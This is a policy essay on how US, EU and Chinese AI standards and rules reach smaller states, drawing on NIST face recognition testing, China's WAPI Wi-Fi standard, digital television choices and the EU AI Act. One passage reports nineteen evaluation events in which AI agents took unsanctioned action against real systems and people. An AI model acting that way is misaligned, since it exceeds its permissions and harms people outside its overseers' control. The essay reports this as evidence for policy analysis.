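# How exporting national AI standards to smaller states shapes global safety norms

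## AI standards, regulations and how they cross borders

A standard is a written agreement about how to do something, such as how wide to make a shipping container, what to print on a food label, or which signals a 5G phone and a mast should exchange. The World Bank (2025) estimates that non-tariff measures such as pesticide limits and labelling rules now affect 90 percent of global trade, up from 15 percent in the late 1990s.

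The United States, the European Union (EU) and China all write rules and testing methods for artificial intelligence (AI), and all three would like other countries to adopt them. Smaller states here are countries with no developer of the most capable AI models and a market too small to make foreign firms redesign their products. Such a state can often choose among several ready-made sets of rules, or may find that a foreign set has arrived with the software it bought. How much these rules improve safety depends on the kind of document the country imports and what it does with it.

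The terms used here come from trade law. A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or methods. The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines it as a document that a recognised body has approved for common and repeated use, and "with which compliance is not mandatory". A technical regulation can have the same content, including rules on packaging and labels, but a government has made it compulsory. Conformity assessment is any procedure for checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard or regulation, such as sampling, testing, inspection or certification.

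The Lao Trade Portal's *Technical Regulations*, a guide for firms that trade with Laos, explains that a product can enter the market if it departs from a standard but not if it fails a technical regulation. A regulator can turn a standard into a technical regulation by referring to it, without changing its wording, as the International Trade Centre's *International standards* explains.

### How a voluntary test becomes a legal requirement

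Face recognition is the clearest AI example. Developers can voluntarily submit face recognition algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, which runs them on collections of photographs and publishes the error rates. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes a 2024 round on video footage that developers anywhere in the world could enter free of charge. They signed an agreement, fitted their code to a published interface and sent NIST a link to an encrypted package.

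Buyers then began to ask for the results. A NIST evaluation is an unspoken minimum or an explicit condition in many public and private contracts, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency, for example, invited bids by March 2023 for face recognition software at the country's borders. Officers would compare arriving foreigners with their visa photographs, and departing Pakistanis with a database of up to a million faces. The agency wrote that "NIST compliance is mandatory" but did not name a test or an error rate. It set its own figures, including a matching score of at least 95 percent for arrivals and an answer within two seconds, but tied neither to any NIST measurement. A bidder would have had to guess what compliance meant, since NIST publishes guidance on many subjects and its face recognition tests report measurements rather than a pass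 or fail.

Virginia's legislators were much more exact. In 2022 they temporarily allowed police to use face recognition in investigations, according to Virginia DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency. Under the Code of Virginia, the state's purchasing office could approve only software that NIST had evaluated and that reached at least 98 percent true positives on one or more relevant NIST datasets. The office went beyond the statute, according to *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025) from the Virginia Department of General Services, to which it belongs. It required 98 percent on five datasets for one-to-one comparison, or on three when the software searches a whole database. Vendors had to submit new NIST results every year, and police had to confirm with the vendor that they were running the version that passed.

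Virginia's statute works much like a technical regulation, although it binds only the police, not private buyers. NIST's test, the yearly proof, the published list of approved algorithms and the version check are all forms of conformity assessment. No country took the test through every stage in order, and Virginia's law predates Pakistan's tender. But the same voluntary procedure was written into a contract in one place and a statute in another.

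Virginia chose both the 98 percent figure and the measure it applies to. This matters for any country that borrows a test, because the choice of measure determines much of what the law will protect against. By itself, a true-positive rate measures how often the software finds the right face when that face is there, but not how often it offers a wrong one, which is the error that can send police after an innocent person.

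Virginia's legislators wrote the "Face Recognition Vendor Test" into the law by name. NIST has since split that programme in two and renamed both halves, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. NIST kept the procedures unchanged, so no harm came of it, but Virginia had tied its law to a programme that another body can alter or stop. Virginians, unlike Pakistanis, at least elect members of the Congress that funds NIST.

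### The bodies that write the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, is the largest international standards body and has issued some 20,000 standards over seven decades. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic equipment. ISO and the IEC run a joint committee on information technology, whose subcommittee 42 writes AI standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and its members are governments. Governments disagree about which bodies' standards legally count as international, and the answer has consequences.

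The EU asks CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical equipment, to write harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited such a standard, authorities presume that a firm that follows it complies with EU law.

NIST tests AI models in general, somewhat as it tests face recognition, through a small centre that works under voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand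 causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre's testing may be starting to develop as face recognition testing did, since NIST lists an agreement to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. But the centre's results are now less dependable for any foreign government that relied on its reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a body with $10 million a year and no permanent head that has stopped publishing its research.

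China's main body for AI safety standards is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to an agenda published by SESEC (2026), Europe's standards observer in China. The regulator can make TC260's voluntary standards compulsory. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI 2025) lists TC260 as the Chinese mirror of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security, so it follows that subcommittee's work and submits Chinese positions to it. A separate Chinese committee mirrors the subcommittee on AI, but AI safety has become a large part of TC260's work. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), it dominated the committee's spring 2026 meeting in Zhuhai. In May TC260 issued guidelines on the ethics and safety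 of AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) described as a reference document with no binding force of its own.

### Models from two countries

Most governments have no leading AI developer to regulate at home. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions produced 35, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). An earlier edition of the chapter counted 50 and 30, with five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The figures changed because the research group Epoch AI keeps adding to the underlying list. Stanford HAI notes that Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. The count therefore measures prominence better than capability.

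*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) draws a sharper line, based on computing power. It takes its threshold from a California law that applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By published estimates, no developer headquartered in the twenty jurisdictions had crossed that threshold by 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada build smaller general-purpose models. According to the paper, each of the twenty "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". That is truer of Kenya or Chile than of the EU, which is also in the sample and whose market is large enough that leaving it would be costly for a developer.

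### What a requirement asks for

Many requirements concern only how an organisation runs itself. Management-system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, require firms to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and review their own work. Pakistan's FIA required every bidder to hold ISO certificates for three older standards of this type, covering quality, information security and environmental management. Much of the appeal of certificates is that a purchasing officer can check one in a minute. But two firms with identical certificates can sell software with very different error rates, because the auditor examined the firm's procedures, not the software's performance.

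Application-level duties fall on whoever sells or uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring or policing. One example is Virginia's accuracy rule, which applies directly to the product. Such duties also suit a government with no AI industry, because its inspectors can reach the police department or employer even when the developer is on another continent. But a good test score covers only part of the risk. The Virginia Department of General Services warned that fair outcomes also depend on trained examiners and sound investigative practice.

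A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other firms build products on it. Model-level duties apply to the developer of such a model. A government might require the developer to test before release whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Schwab and colleagues treat these duties separately from rules on applications because training determines what a model can do, every product built on the model inherits those abilities, and no single application reveals them. They cite nineteen events that the UK AI Security Institute recorded in July 2026, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Evaluators found these events by testing the models' capabilities, and a country that inspects only its hiring software and police cameras would probably have missed them.

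Whether smaller states should pursue model-level duties is disputed. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out in order to test it, says that countries outside the frontier cannot bind developers in the United States, and that their useful work lies in governing how people deploy the models. If he is right, these countries can realistically hope only for application-level rules. Models with dangerous abilities would still reach them, though, and their safety would then depend on rules that others make and enforce.

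### How far a requirement has spread

A country can adopt a foreign text without creating any legal duty, as when its standards body republishes an ISO document or a ministry copies a paragraph into a national strategy. A duty is binding when someone faces a legal consequence for ignoring it, whether under a statute or a contract. Enforcement also requires someone with the authority and means to check compliance, who acts on the findings. In practice, the gap between text and duty is wide. Schwab and colleagues write that the AI rules of the twenty jurisdictions they studied "converge on form, but diverge on force".

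On this scale, the FIA's sentence about NIST got only as far as binding the bidders. An official probably could not have rejected a bid for breaking it, because the agency had not said which test to apply. Virginia's rule went further, and the published list is evidence that the purchasing office compared algorithms with the threshold. The list does not show whether any police department had to give up a product that was missing from it.

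Foreign regulation can also protect users in a country that has no AI law, because a developer that changes its model to satisfy a regulator elsewhere may release the changed model everywhere. The enforcement happens abroad, and the country has no say in whether it continues.

Standards reach smaller states by several routes. Firms that want to sell in the EU may apply its rules worldwide, or other governments may copy those rules into their own law. Both patterns are known as the Brussels effect. World trade law presses governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. Committees at ISO, IEC and ITU write documents that national bodies then adopt, often word for word. The United States promotes its approach through trade deals and through export packages that bundle American chips, models and software. China supplies technology, training and new institutions, including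 the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative.

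## What happened when countries competed over Wi-Fi, mobile and television standards

Governments competed to export standards for wireless networks, mobile phones and television long before they competed over AI. These compatibility standards let equipment work together. Each one becomes more valuable as more people use it, because each user can connect to more devices and factories can make the parts in larger, cheaper batches. Economists call this a network effect.

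### Why a small country usually joins the larger network

Suppose two large countries, A and B, have each developed a wireless standard. Each would like everyone to use its own, since its firms hold the patents and have a head start in making the equipment. But both would rather share either standard than split the market. The table shows each country's score for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
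|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A uses B's standard | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If both use A's standard, neither gains by switching alone: A would drop from 4 to 1, and B from 3 to 2. The same is true in reverse if both use B's. Either agreement would therefore last, and the countries compete over which one to make. While each keeps its own standard, both get 2. Either could get 3 by adopting the other's standard, but would rather wait for the other to switch, which would give it 4. A country with a very large home market may not mind waiting. If going alone were worth 3.5 to B, it would keep its own standard whatever A did.

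The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied this kind of reasoning to broadcasting, satellites and telephone networks in a 1991 article, *Global Communications and National Power*. He argued that states in these fields mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the table, those outcomes are the two shared standards. Relative power decided which point states reached. They never created common rules for radio broadcasting, where power was lopsided and they did not agree on basic principles. They did create rules for the radio spectrum, which no state could divide up by itself, and changed them as the balance of power shifted.

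Suppose a small country, C, has 5 million households and no standard of its own, while A's standard has 100 million households and B's has 60 million. If every 10 million households on a network save each member $1 over the life of its equipment, joining A saves each household in C $10, or $50 million in all, and joining B saves $30 million. C will join A unless B's standard is better by more than $20 million in some other way.

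B can change C's choice by offering a little over $20 million in cash, loans, free decoders or waived royalties. B can afford this because adding C's 5 million households would save each of its own 60 million households 50 cents, or $30 million in total, before any profit on equipment. But C is worth more to A, about $50 million, and A can keep C by bidding just over $10 million. So the smaller network tends to win a small country when the larger network's owner does not think the country is worth a bid. C does best by negotiating with both. Once C joins the smaller network, the subsidy stops, but its people keep buying that network's equipment.

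### China's attempt to replace Wi-Fi security

In the early 2000s, attackers could break the encryption in the original Wi-Fi standard. China responded with WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), which relies on a central authentication server that both the user's device and the access point, the box that broadcasts the network, are already set up to recognize. The server checks the identity of both before they connect, which keeps users from joining fake networks and blocks unauthorized devices. The encryption could use a Chinese cipher, SMS4, whose design the government kept secret until January 2006.

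China issued its WAPI standard in May 2003, and it was to become compulsory in December, according to Rollins's *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (2004), a presentation for the US trade association that lobbied against the rule. In November the government moved the deadline to June 2004, and in December it named the Chinese firms that any foreign manufacturer would have to work with. Cromer's *China's WAPI Policy* (2005) puts their number at two dozen. Anyone could download the Wi-Fi specification for free, but to use WAPI a foreign company had to negotiate a licence with a Chinese firm, which might be a competitor and could set a high price or ask for technology in return.

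In March 2004, Cromer reports, Intel gave notice that it would stop delivering Wi-Fi chips to China by May, and the chipmaker Broadcom also decided to stop selling there. That month the US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative sent a joint letter to the Chinese government. They wrote that China would be the only country to impose a specific encryption standard on ordinary consumers, and that forcing firms to transfer technology appeared to break its WTO commitments. On 21 April Vice Premier Wu Yi announced that the standard, WAPI, would be delayed indefinitely. According to the US trade representative's office (USTR), China also promised to revise WAPI in light of foreign firms' comments and to take part in international standards bodies.

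China's enormous home market should have made going alone attractive, but its computer makers sold laptops with Wi-Fi, and the Americans had warned that WAPI would cut Chinese products off from the world market. This commercial risk probably mattered at least as much as the legal argument, which no WTO panel ever heard.

The dispute then moved to ISO, where a standard needs votes from national standards bodies. The Chinese delegation withdrew from a working group meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005, alleging unfair treatment, as Liu (2005) reported in *ISO meeting fails to back WAPI standard*. By then the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose 802.11 working group writes the Wi-Fi standard, had repaired the flaw that China had used to justify its own standard. The IEEE's 2004 amendment, 802.11i, has the device and the access point prove to each other that they hold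 the same key without sending it, and encrypts traffic with a published cipher. In October 2005 China's proposal and the IEEE's went to parallel fast-track ballots.

When voting closed on 7 March 2006, WAPI had received eight votes in favour and 17 against, and 802.11i had received 24 in favour and three against, according to an ISO statement reported by IT World Canada. InformationWeek's percentages, 22 for WAPI and 86 for 802.11i, do not match those counts, but the margin is wide either way. In comments attached to their votes, some members objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed some of the security algorithms, and that WAPI appeared to be incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. The IEEE group also complained that WAPI's supporters would not give working devices to companies outside China.

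The Chinese group behind WAPI blamed "dirty tricks" by the IEEE, according to *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused*, a commentary from the week after the vote. Some voting members remarked on the intense lobbying, and New Zealand's standards body thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions later. Still, the secrecy around WAPI's cipher, SMS4, was alone a good reason to vote no, because a standards body cannot judge the security of a cipher it has not seen. China published SMS4 only two months before the ballot closed.

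After ISO and the IEC dismissed China's appeals, China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) asked for WAPI to become a separate international standard alongside Wi-Fi. China submitted WAPI again in late 2009, arguing that 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, had serious security loopholes. IEEE 802 (2010), the IEEE committee responsible for local networks, replied that there were no known attacks on 802.11's mandatory security features.

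WAPI passed its first vote in early 2010. Kenya and the Czech Republic were among the countries that voted for the project and promised to work on it, but neither joined the talks that followed. Supporters that only vote are of limited use in a standards committee, because the text depends on who answers the comments. By November 2011 the remaining delegations were making some progress. Myles's *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Atlanta in Nov 11* (2011) record that the IEEE group could accept wording that dropped the claims against Wi-Fi. That month, according to IEEE 802.11 (2012), China withdrew WAPI from the committee. Its reasons are still unclear.

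In China, WAPI survived as a feature that few people use. The government gave it preference in its own purchasing. The authorities would not certify phones with ordinary Wi-Fi, so the first iPhones officially sold there had no Wi-Fi at all. From 2009 they approved such phones if they also supported WAPI, and Apple and Dell added it. But a phone with both systems connects to whatever the nearest access point uses, which is almost always Wi-Fi.

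The IEEE's engineers had won the market, but many governments did not regard IEEE standards as international, a status that carries weight in trade law. So by 2011 the group was planning to send more of its standards to ISO and the IEC for approval.

### GSM and TD-SCDMA

Europe was more successful with GSM, a digital mobile phone standard. In the 1980s European countries ran several incompatible analogue phone networks, and they agreed on GSM as a common successor before rival digital systems were established. GSM therefore started with many countries committed to it, and operators elsewhere could buy phones and equipment that manufacturers were making in bulk. InformationWeek credits this strategy with helping to launch Ericsson and Nokia as global companies, and suggests that China hoped to do the same. But WAPI had to compete with a standard that was already in millions of laptops.

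China also developed a third-generation (3G) mobile standard, TD-SCDMA. FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* likened it to WAPI, as another way to rely less on foreign technology. The United States objected to any plan to impose it. In April 2004, China promised to let phone companies choose their own 3G standard. According to *The U.S.-China Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade (JCCT)*, it promised in 2006 to issue licences for all 3G standards without favouring one.

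In 2009 the Chinese government issued licences for three 3G standards and gave the one for TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator. Unlike WAPI, TD-SCDMA had been accepted by the ITU as one of several international standards, and China Mobile was now building a network for it. It still hardly spread beyond China. Foreign operators that chose a rival standard could buy equipment from more suppliers, and their customers could use the same phones when they travelled.

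### Digital television, where smaller states did the buying

Most smaller states never had a wireless standard to defend, but they had to choose one for television. When countries moved from analogue to digital broadcasting, they could choose from four systems: ATSC from the United States, DVB-T from Europe, ISDB-T from Japan and later DTMB from China. A television that decodes only one of them cannot receive broadcasts in the others. Tech and Walters (2010), in *Digital Television Broadcast Adoption In Latin America*, counted about 30 countries that chose a standard because they had developed it themselves or with their region. The rest, well over 150, had to adopt one developed elsewhere.

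Network size alone would have favored the European television standard, DVB, nearly everywhere. By its developers' own count, customers already had more than 500 million DVB receivers of all kinds, against roughly 80 million each for the American and Japanese systems. Much of Africa planned to adopt DVB, but most of South America chose the Japanese standard because of Brazil.

Brazil had more than 120 million television viewers, who bought 10 million sets a year, and backers of the American, European and Japanese systems all lobbied it to adopt theirs. Tech and Walters describe the offers. The Americans proposed a single standard for the whole hemisphere, which would give Brazilian factories a large export market, and a US government agency set aside $150 million for American companies to invest in Brazilian technology projects. The Europeans, including executives from Nokia, Philips and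 Siemens, promised the low prices that come with a large network. Japan offered to train engineers and help develop the electronics industry, possibly with a semiconductor factory. It also waived some royalties, helped finance the changeover through its state development bank, and let Brazil modify the standard.

Brazil chose the Japanese television standard, ISDB-T, in 2006, though foreign offers were only part of the reason. ISDB-T let television companies broadcast to mobile phones without going through a phone company. Broadcasters lobbied for it and phone companies opposed it. The communications minister had past ties to TV Globo, the largest broadcaster.

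Three years later Japan had built no chip factory in Brazil and had no plans to, according to Robert Graves, the American standard's chief promoter, quoted in HDTV Magazine's *DTV Around the World* (2010). Graves had a motive to discredit Japan's offer because his standard had lost. He called the factory a promise, but the memorandum between the two governments seems to have raised it only as a possibility. Brazil had committed itself by then, so it had little left to bargain with even if Japan had promised more.

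Brazil's version of the standard had few users, and buyers complained about the price of decoder boxes, as TV Technology's *Argentina Favoring Brazilian Version of ISDB-T for Terrestrial DTV* noted. Every neighbour that joined would help lower the price, so Brazil began exporting the standard alongside Japan. Peru adopted the Brazilian version, reportedly under pressure from Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, according to TV Technology's *Latin America Goes its Own Way on DTV*. A commentator in TVyVideo's *How was the process in Peru* welcomed the decision because it would strengthen the alliance with Brazil. Argentina had chosen the American standard in 1998 but later reconsidered, and it adopted the Brazilian version in August 2009.

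Chile had done the most careful technical work. Engineers at the Pontifical Catholic University compared the American, European and Japanese systems and recommended the European one, which used bandwidth more efficiently and had cheaper receivers. They added that the price gap might narrow if Brazil's adoption enlarged the market for Japanese-type sets. In September 2009 the government instead chose the Brazilian version of the Japanese system. President Michelle Bachelet said that it gave better reception in Chile's terrain, according to TV Technology's *Chile Adopts Japan's DTV Standard*. By then Brazil, Peru and Argentina had all chosen it, which weakened the engineers' argument about price and shows how neighbours' decisions can change a small country's best choice after it has studied its options.

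Uruguay switched standards, probably because it lies between Argentina and Brazil. In 2009 TV Technology listed it among the countries that had adopted the European standard, but *Digital TV*, from Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists it among the adopters of the Japanese one. The ministry names fifteen adopters, some as far away as Botswana, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. ARIB, the Japanese industry body for radio standards, puts the total at 20 countries. The adopters also set up a forum to keep their versions compatible. Peru hosted the first meeting in September 2009, and Ecuador and Uruguay each hosted a later one. Smaller states thus had some say in how the standard developed after adopting it.

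Colombia instead chose the European standard in 2008, after holding 13 public forums with all four developers. It did so mainly because poorer households could afford the receivers, though it also compared the offers of cooperation and technology transfer. The director of its television commission expected the neighbouring countries to pay attention, but Brazil, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela all use the Japanese system today. Colombians were not necessarily worse off, since manufacturers can supply cheap receivers for a standard with hundreds of millions of users elsewhere, even if neighbouring countries don't use it. Mexico kept the American standard, ATSC. It had helped to develop ATSC for 15 years, its television producers sold programmes to Spanish speakers in the United States, and the two countries' border cities shared an audience.

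Fewer countries adopted China's standard, DTMB, and most of them were poorer. Cuba's communications ministry says that tests in 2007 and 2009 showed DTMB to be the most suitable for its reception and error correction. DVB's *Digital TV standards being considered in Cuba* (2009) reported that a forum in Havana compared it with the European and Japanese systems, and did not mention the American one. In June 2011 Cuba signed a memorandum on industrial cooperation with China's economic planning agency, and the ministry stresses that Cuba can develop and make the sets and decoders itself. China donated the decoder boxes for the first trial in Havana, according to Associated Press (2013), and users paid about 30 cents each. The ministry lists a shortage of receivers among the programme's later difficulties. This was a predictable problem because Cuba was the only country in the Americas on the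 Chinese system, as Forrester noted in *Cuba adopts Chinese TV standard* (2013).

Laos and Cambodia also adopted the Chinese standard. In 2018 they promised to keep working with China on the switch to digital television, which Laos hoped to finish by 2020, according to ABU's *Laos, Cambodia forge ahead with China on digital TV cooperation* (2018). China had an advantage there that it lacked in Cuba, because Laos borders China and Cambodia borders Laos.

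Governments usually gave technical reasons for their choices, and these deserve some scepticism. Colombia, Chile and Cuba each said that the winner suited local terrain or gave the best reception, but they chose three different systems. Tech and Walters observed that technical differences can seem important when a country is deciding and minor afterwards. They studied only four countries and warned against using their findings to predict other choices. Even so, price, finance, local industry and neighbours' decisions explain most countries' choices better than technical differences do.

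### Why safety rules do not spread the same way

A television that cannot decode the local signal shows a blank screen. Buyers notice immediately and return it, so shops soon stop stocking such sets and the government hardly needs to inspect them. Nothing comparable happens when a firm ignores a safety rule. A hiring program that nobody has tested for bias reads the same files and produces the same kind of ranked list as a tested one. Skipping the test saves money, and the program still works with everything else on the customer's computer.

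In the television example, C gained $10 per household by joining 100 million others. Suppose that testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs its developer $5 million. If a hundred developers already run the test, the next one saves nothing by joining them and still has to pay the $5 million, because its untested model already connects to the same websites and software. C's government also has less reason to act, because tests that larger countries require may already protect its people.

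Buyers sometimes demand safety themselves. A border agency wants face recognition software that finds the right person, which is one reason contracts in Pakistan and elsewhere refer to NIST's tests. But the market mostly rewards safety that the buyer experiences, so it does less to protect other people, such as those the software wrongly matches or those an attacker harms with the help of a general-purpose model.

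Safety rules also have a network effect, though a weaker one. A developer that must satisfy twenty governments would much rather run one test than twenty, so it will press them to agree on one. That pressure gives governments that have decided to have a rule a reason to adopt the same one. It does not favour a strict rule, since a single lax test saves the developer even more.

A safety rule therefore needs another way to spread across borders, such as a market that excludes products that fail it or a law enforced by inspectors. WAPI shows that the pull of a market may not be enough. China had well over a billion consumers, yet Intel threatened to leave because it expected compliance to cost more than the sales were worth. An AI developer would have less reason to hesitate before leaving a country of five million.

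The third way is to bundle a safety feature into something that people want for other reasons, and the older standards are more encouraging here. When 802.11i became part of Wi-Fi, strong encryption reached countries whose governments had never considered it. Japan's television standard included a system that can send emergency warnings to special receivers through the broadcast signal. A Government of Japan article on the system's launch in Peru shows a siren connected to one of these receivers. Peru gained this way to warn people about disasters partly because it wanted digital television, although someone in Peru still has to send the warnings.

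A country that adopts a standard for its cheap equipment usually adopts the specification's other features too, whether or not they protect anyone. This is one reason Chinese companies' proposals for facial recognition standards at the ITU have worried outsiders.

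## How European Union rules reach other countries

Network effects do little to spread safety rules, so a government that wants foreign firms to follow its rules needs something it can withhold from them. The EU can withhold access to its market of 450 million consumers. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named the spread of EU rules through market access the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article, and both supporters and skeptics of the EU's influence over AI use her terms.

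### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that the EU can set rules for much of the world without negotiating with anyone, if five conditions hold. Its market must be so large that firms would lose a lot by leaving. It must have regulators with the expertise and powers to punish violations. It must choose strict rules, because a firm that met a lax European rule would still have to meet stricter rules elsewhere. The target of the rule must be inelastic, meaning that firms cannot escape the rule by moving their business. Consumer markets meet this condition because the consumers stay in the EU, whereas a bank can book a trade in another country. The product must also be non-divisible, meaning that making one version for the EU and another for everyone else is impractical or too expensive.

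Of the five conditions, only non-divisibility explains why a customer in Chile gets the same product as a customer in Europe, while the other four explain why a firm obeys EU rules within Europe.

Data protection is the standard example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes how Apple and Google adopted its standards for their whole global market. Bradford calls this the de facto form of the Brussels effect, since no foreign government had to act. In the de jure form, governments copy the rule into their own law, as Brazil did with its 2020 data protection law.

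The GDPR spread abroad through both firms and governments, for reasons particular to data. To comply, firms rebuilt the systems that collect, store and move personal data, and then had no reason to run a weaker system in parallel. Governments copied the law partly to keep data flowing, because the EU lets personal data move freely only to countries whose protection it considers adequate. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit to governments that copy it, because a firm in a country with an identical law would still have to comply with the EU's.

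Firms have also become more willing to offer different versions of their products in different markets. After the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, some American companies redesigned only their European services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article that is otherwise optimistic about the AI Act's reach.

### When one version is cheaper than two

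A firm that has to meet a strict EU rule can sell the strict version everywhere, or keep a laxer version for other markets. Let E be the yearly cost of using the strict version outside the EU, including any sales the firm loses because customers there dislike it. Let S be the yearly cost of keeping a second version. One global version pays when

E < S.

The firm can also leave the EU. If it earns P a year there before compliance costs, and complying there costs C, it stays only if P is greater than C plus the smaller of E and S.

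Suppose a company sells hiring software in the EU and in 30 other countries, and the EU requires it to document the risks. Giving customers elsewhere the same documentation would cost $50,000 per country for translation, updates and staff to answer questions, or $1.5 million in total. Keeping a thinner set of documents for those customers would take one part-time employee and cost $100,000, so the company will keep two sets.

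Suppose that, to comply with EU rules, a developer trains its general-purpose model to refuse requests for help with dangerous biology. Some scientists outside the EU cancel their subscriptions because the refusals annoy them, which costs the developer $20 million a year. Offering a second model without the safeguard would cost $60 million a year for separate final-stage training, testing and servers, so the developer sells the safer model everywhere.

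The result changes again if the developer leaves the model as it is and adds a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous answers. Switching the filter off by country might cost only $1 million.

| EU requirement | E | S | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for hiring software | $1.5 million | $0.1 million | Two versions |
| Safeguard trained into a model | $20 million | $60 million | One version worldwide |
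| Filter in front of the model | $20 million | $1 million | Two versions |

The filter and the trained safeguard might protect people equally well in Europe. They have very different effects in Chile.

E can also be negative. Bradford suggests that customers may prefer AI that meets high standards because it is easier to trust. If so, a firm would gain sales by offering the strict version everywhere. Crum thinks this matters more for AI than it did for earlier digital products, because companies cannot easily establish trust on their own. That seems most plausible for products like medical software, where the buyer bears the risk, and less plausible for safeguards that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

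### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, binds any firm, wherever it is based, that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also binds foreign firms if people in the EU use the output of their systems. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing from a London law firm, gives the example of someone who generates a picture in India and shares it on social media in Europe. The Indian company behind the generator might then owe duties under EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has said that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own to bring a company under the Act, but it has not explained what a company must do to show that a use was unforeseeable. This uncertainty is a burden for small developers in smaller states, and one reason why critics speak of regulatory imperialism.

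Most of the EU AI Act deals with applications of AI. It bans a few practices outright and classes some uses, including hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work, keep logs and let humans oversee them. Providers can often check their own compliance. A business that buys a system and uses it for a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties, although it may know little about how the system works. The Act also requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI, and that providers mark AI-generated content in a way that software can read.

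The European Union requires every developer of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The summary is almost impossible to restrict to Europe, because anyone can read a public document. But Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* accuses the largest developers of evading the requirement to publish one. If they are, readers outside Europe also lose the information.

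The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause major accidents or serious harm to public health or security. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, document the results, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission. Slaughter and May find the class both too wide and too narrow. A specialised model for biological research could be very dangerous without being general-purpose, and a small model that learns from a large one can acquire many of its abilities with much less computing.

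Fines under the EU's AI Act reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. The limit for failing to mark AI-generated content is €15 million or 3 percent, according to *Watermarking AI content*, a guide from the New Zealand law firm Russell McVeagh. For large companies, the higher figure applies in each case. Basing fines on worldwide turnover gives firms more reason to comply in Europe, but it does not discourage them from selling a less compliant version elsewhere.

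### The codes of practice and the missing standards

The EU AI Act sets broad goals and leaves the details to other documents. For high-risk systems, these are harmonised standards, and a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them through a joint committee, JTC 21, which is working on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

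For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a Code of Practice published in 2025. The Code asks developers of systemic-risk models to write a safety and security framework, evaluate each model before release, and send the AI Office a report on it. A separate code, published in 2026, covers the marking of AI-generated content. Signing either code is voluntary. The Commission says that signatories can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but both codes state that following them is not conclusive proof of it. A developer in a smaller state might reasonably ask whether signing is worth the work, and the law firm Slaughter and May could identify few benefits beyond goodwill and a better starting position in any dispute.

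In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; the AI Office can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
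| 2 December 2026 | Marking by AI systems that were already on the market; a new ban on apps that make fake nude images of people |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

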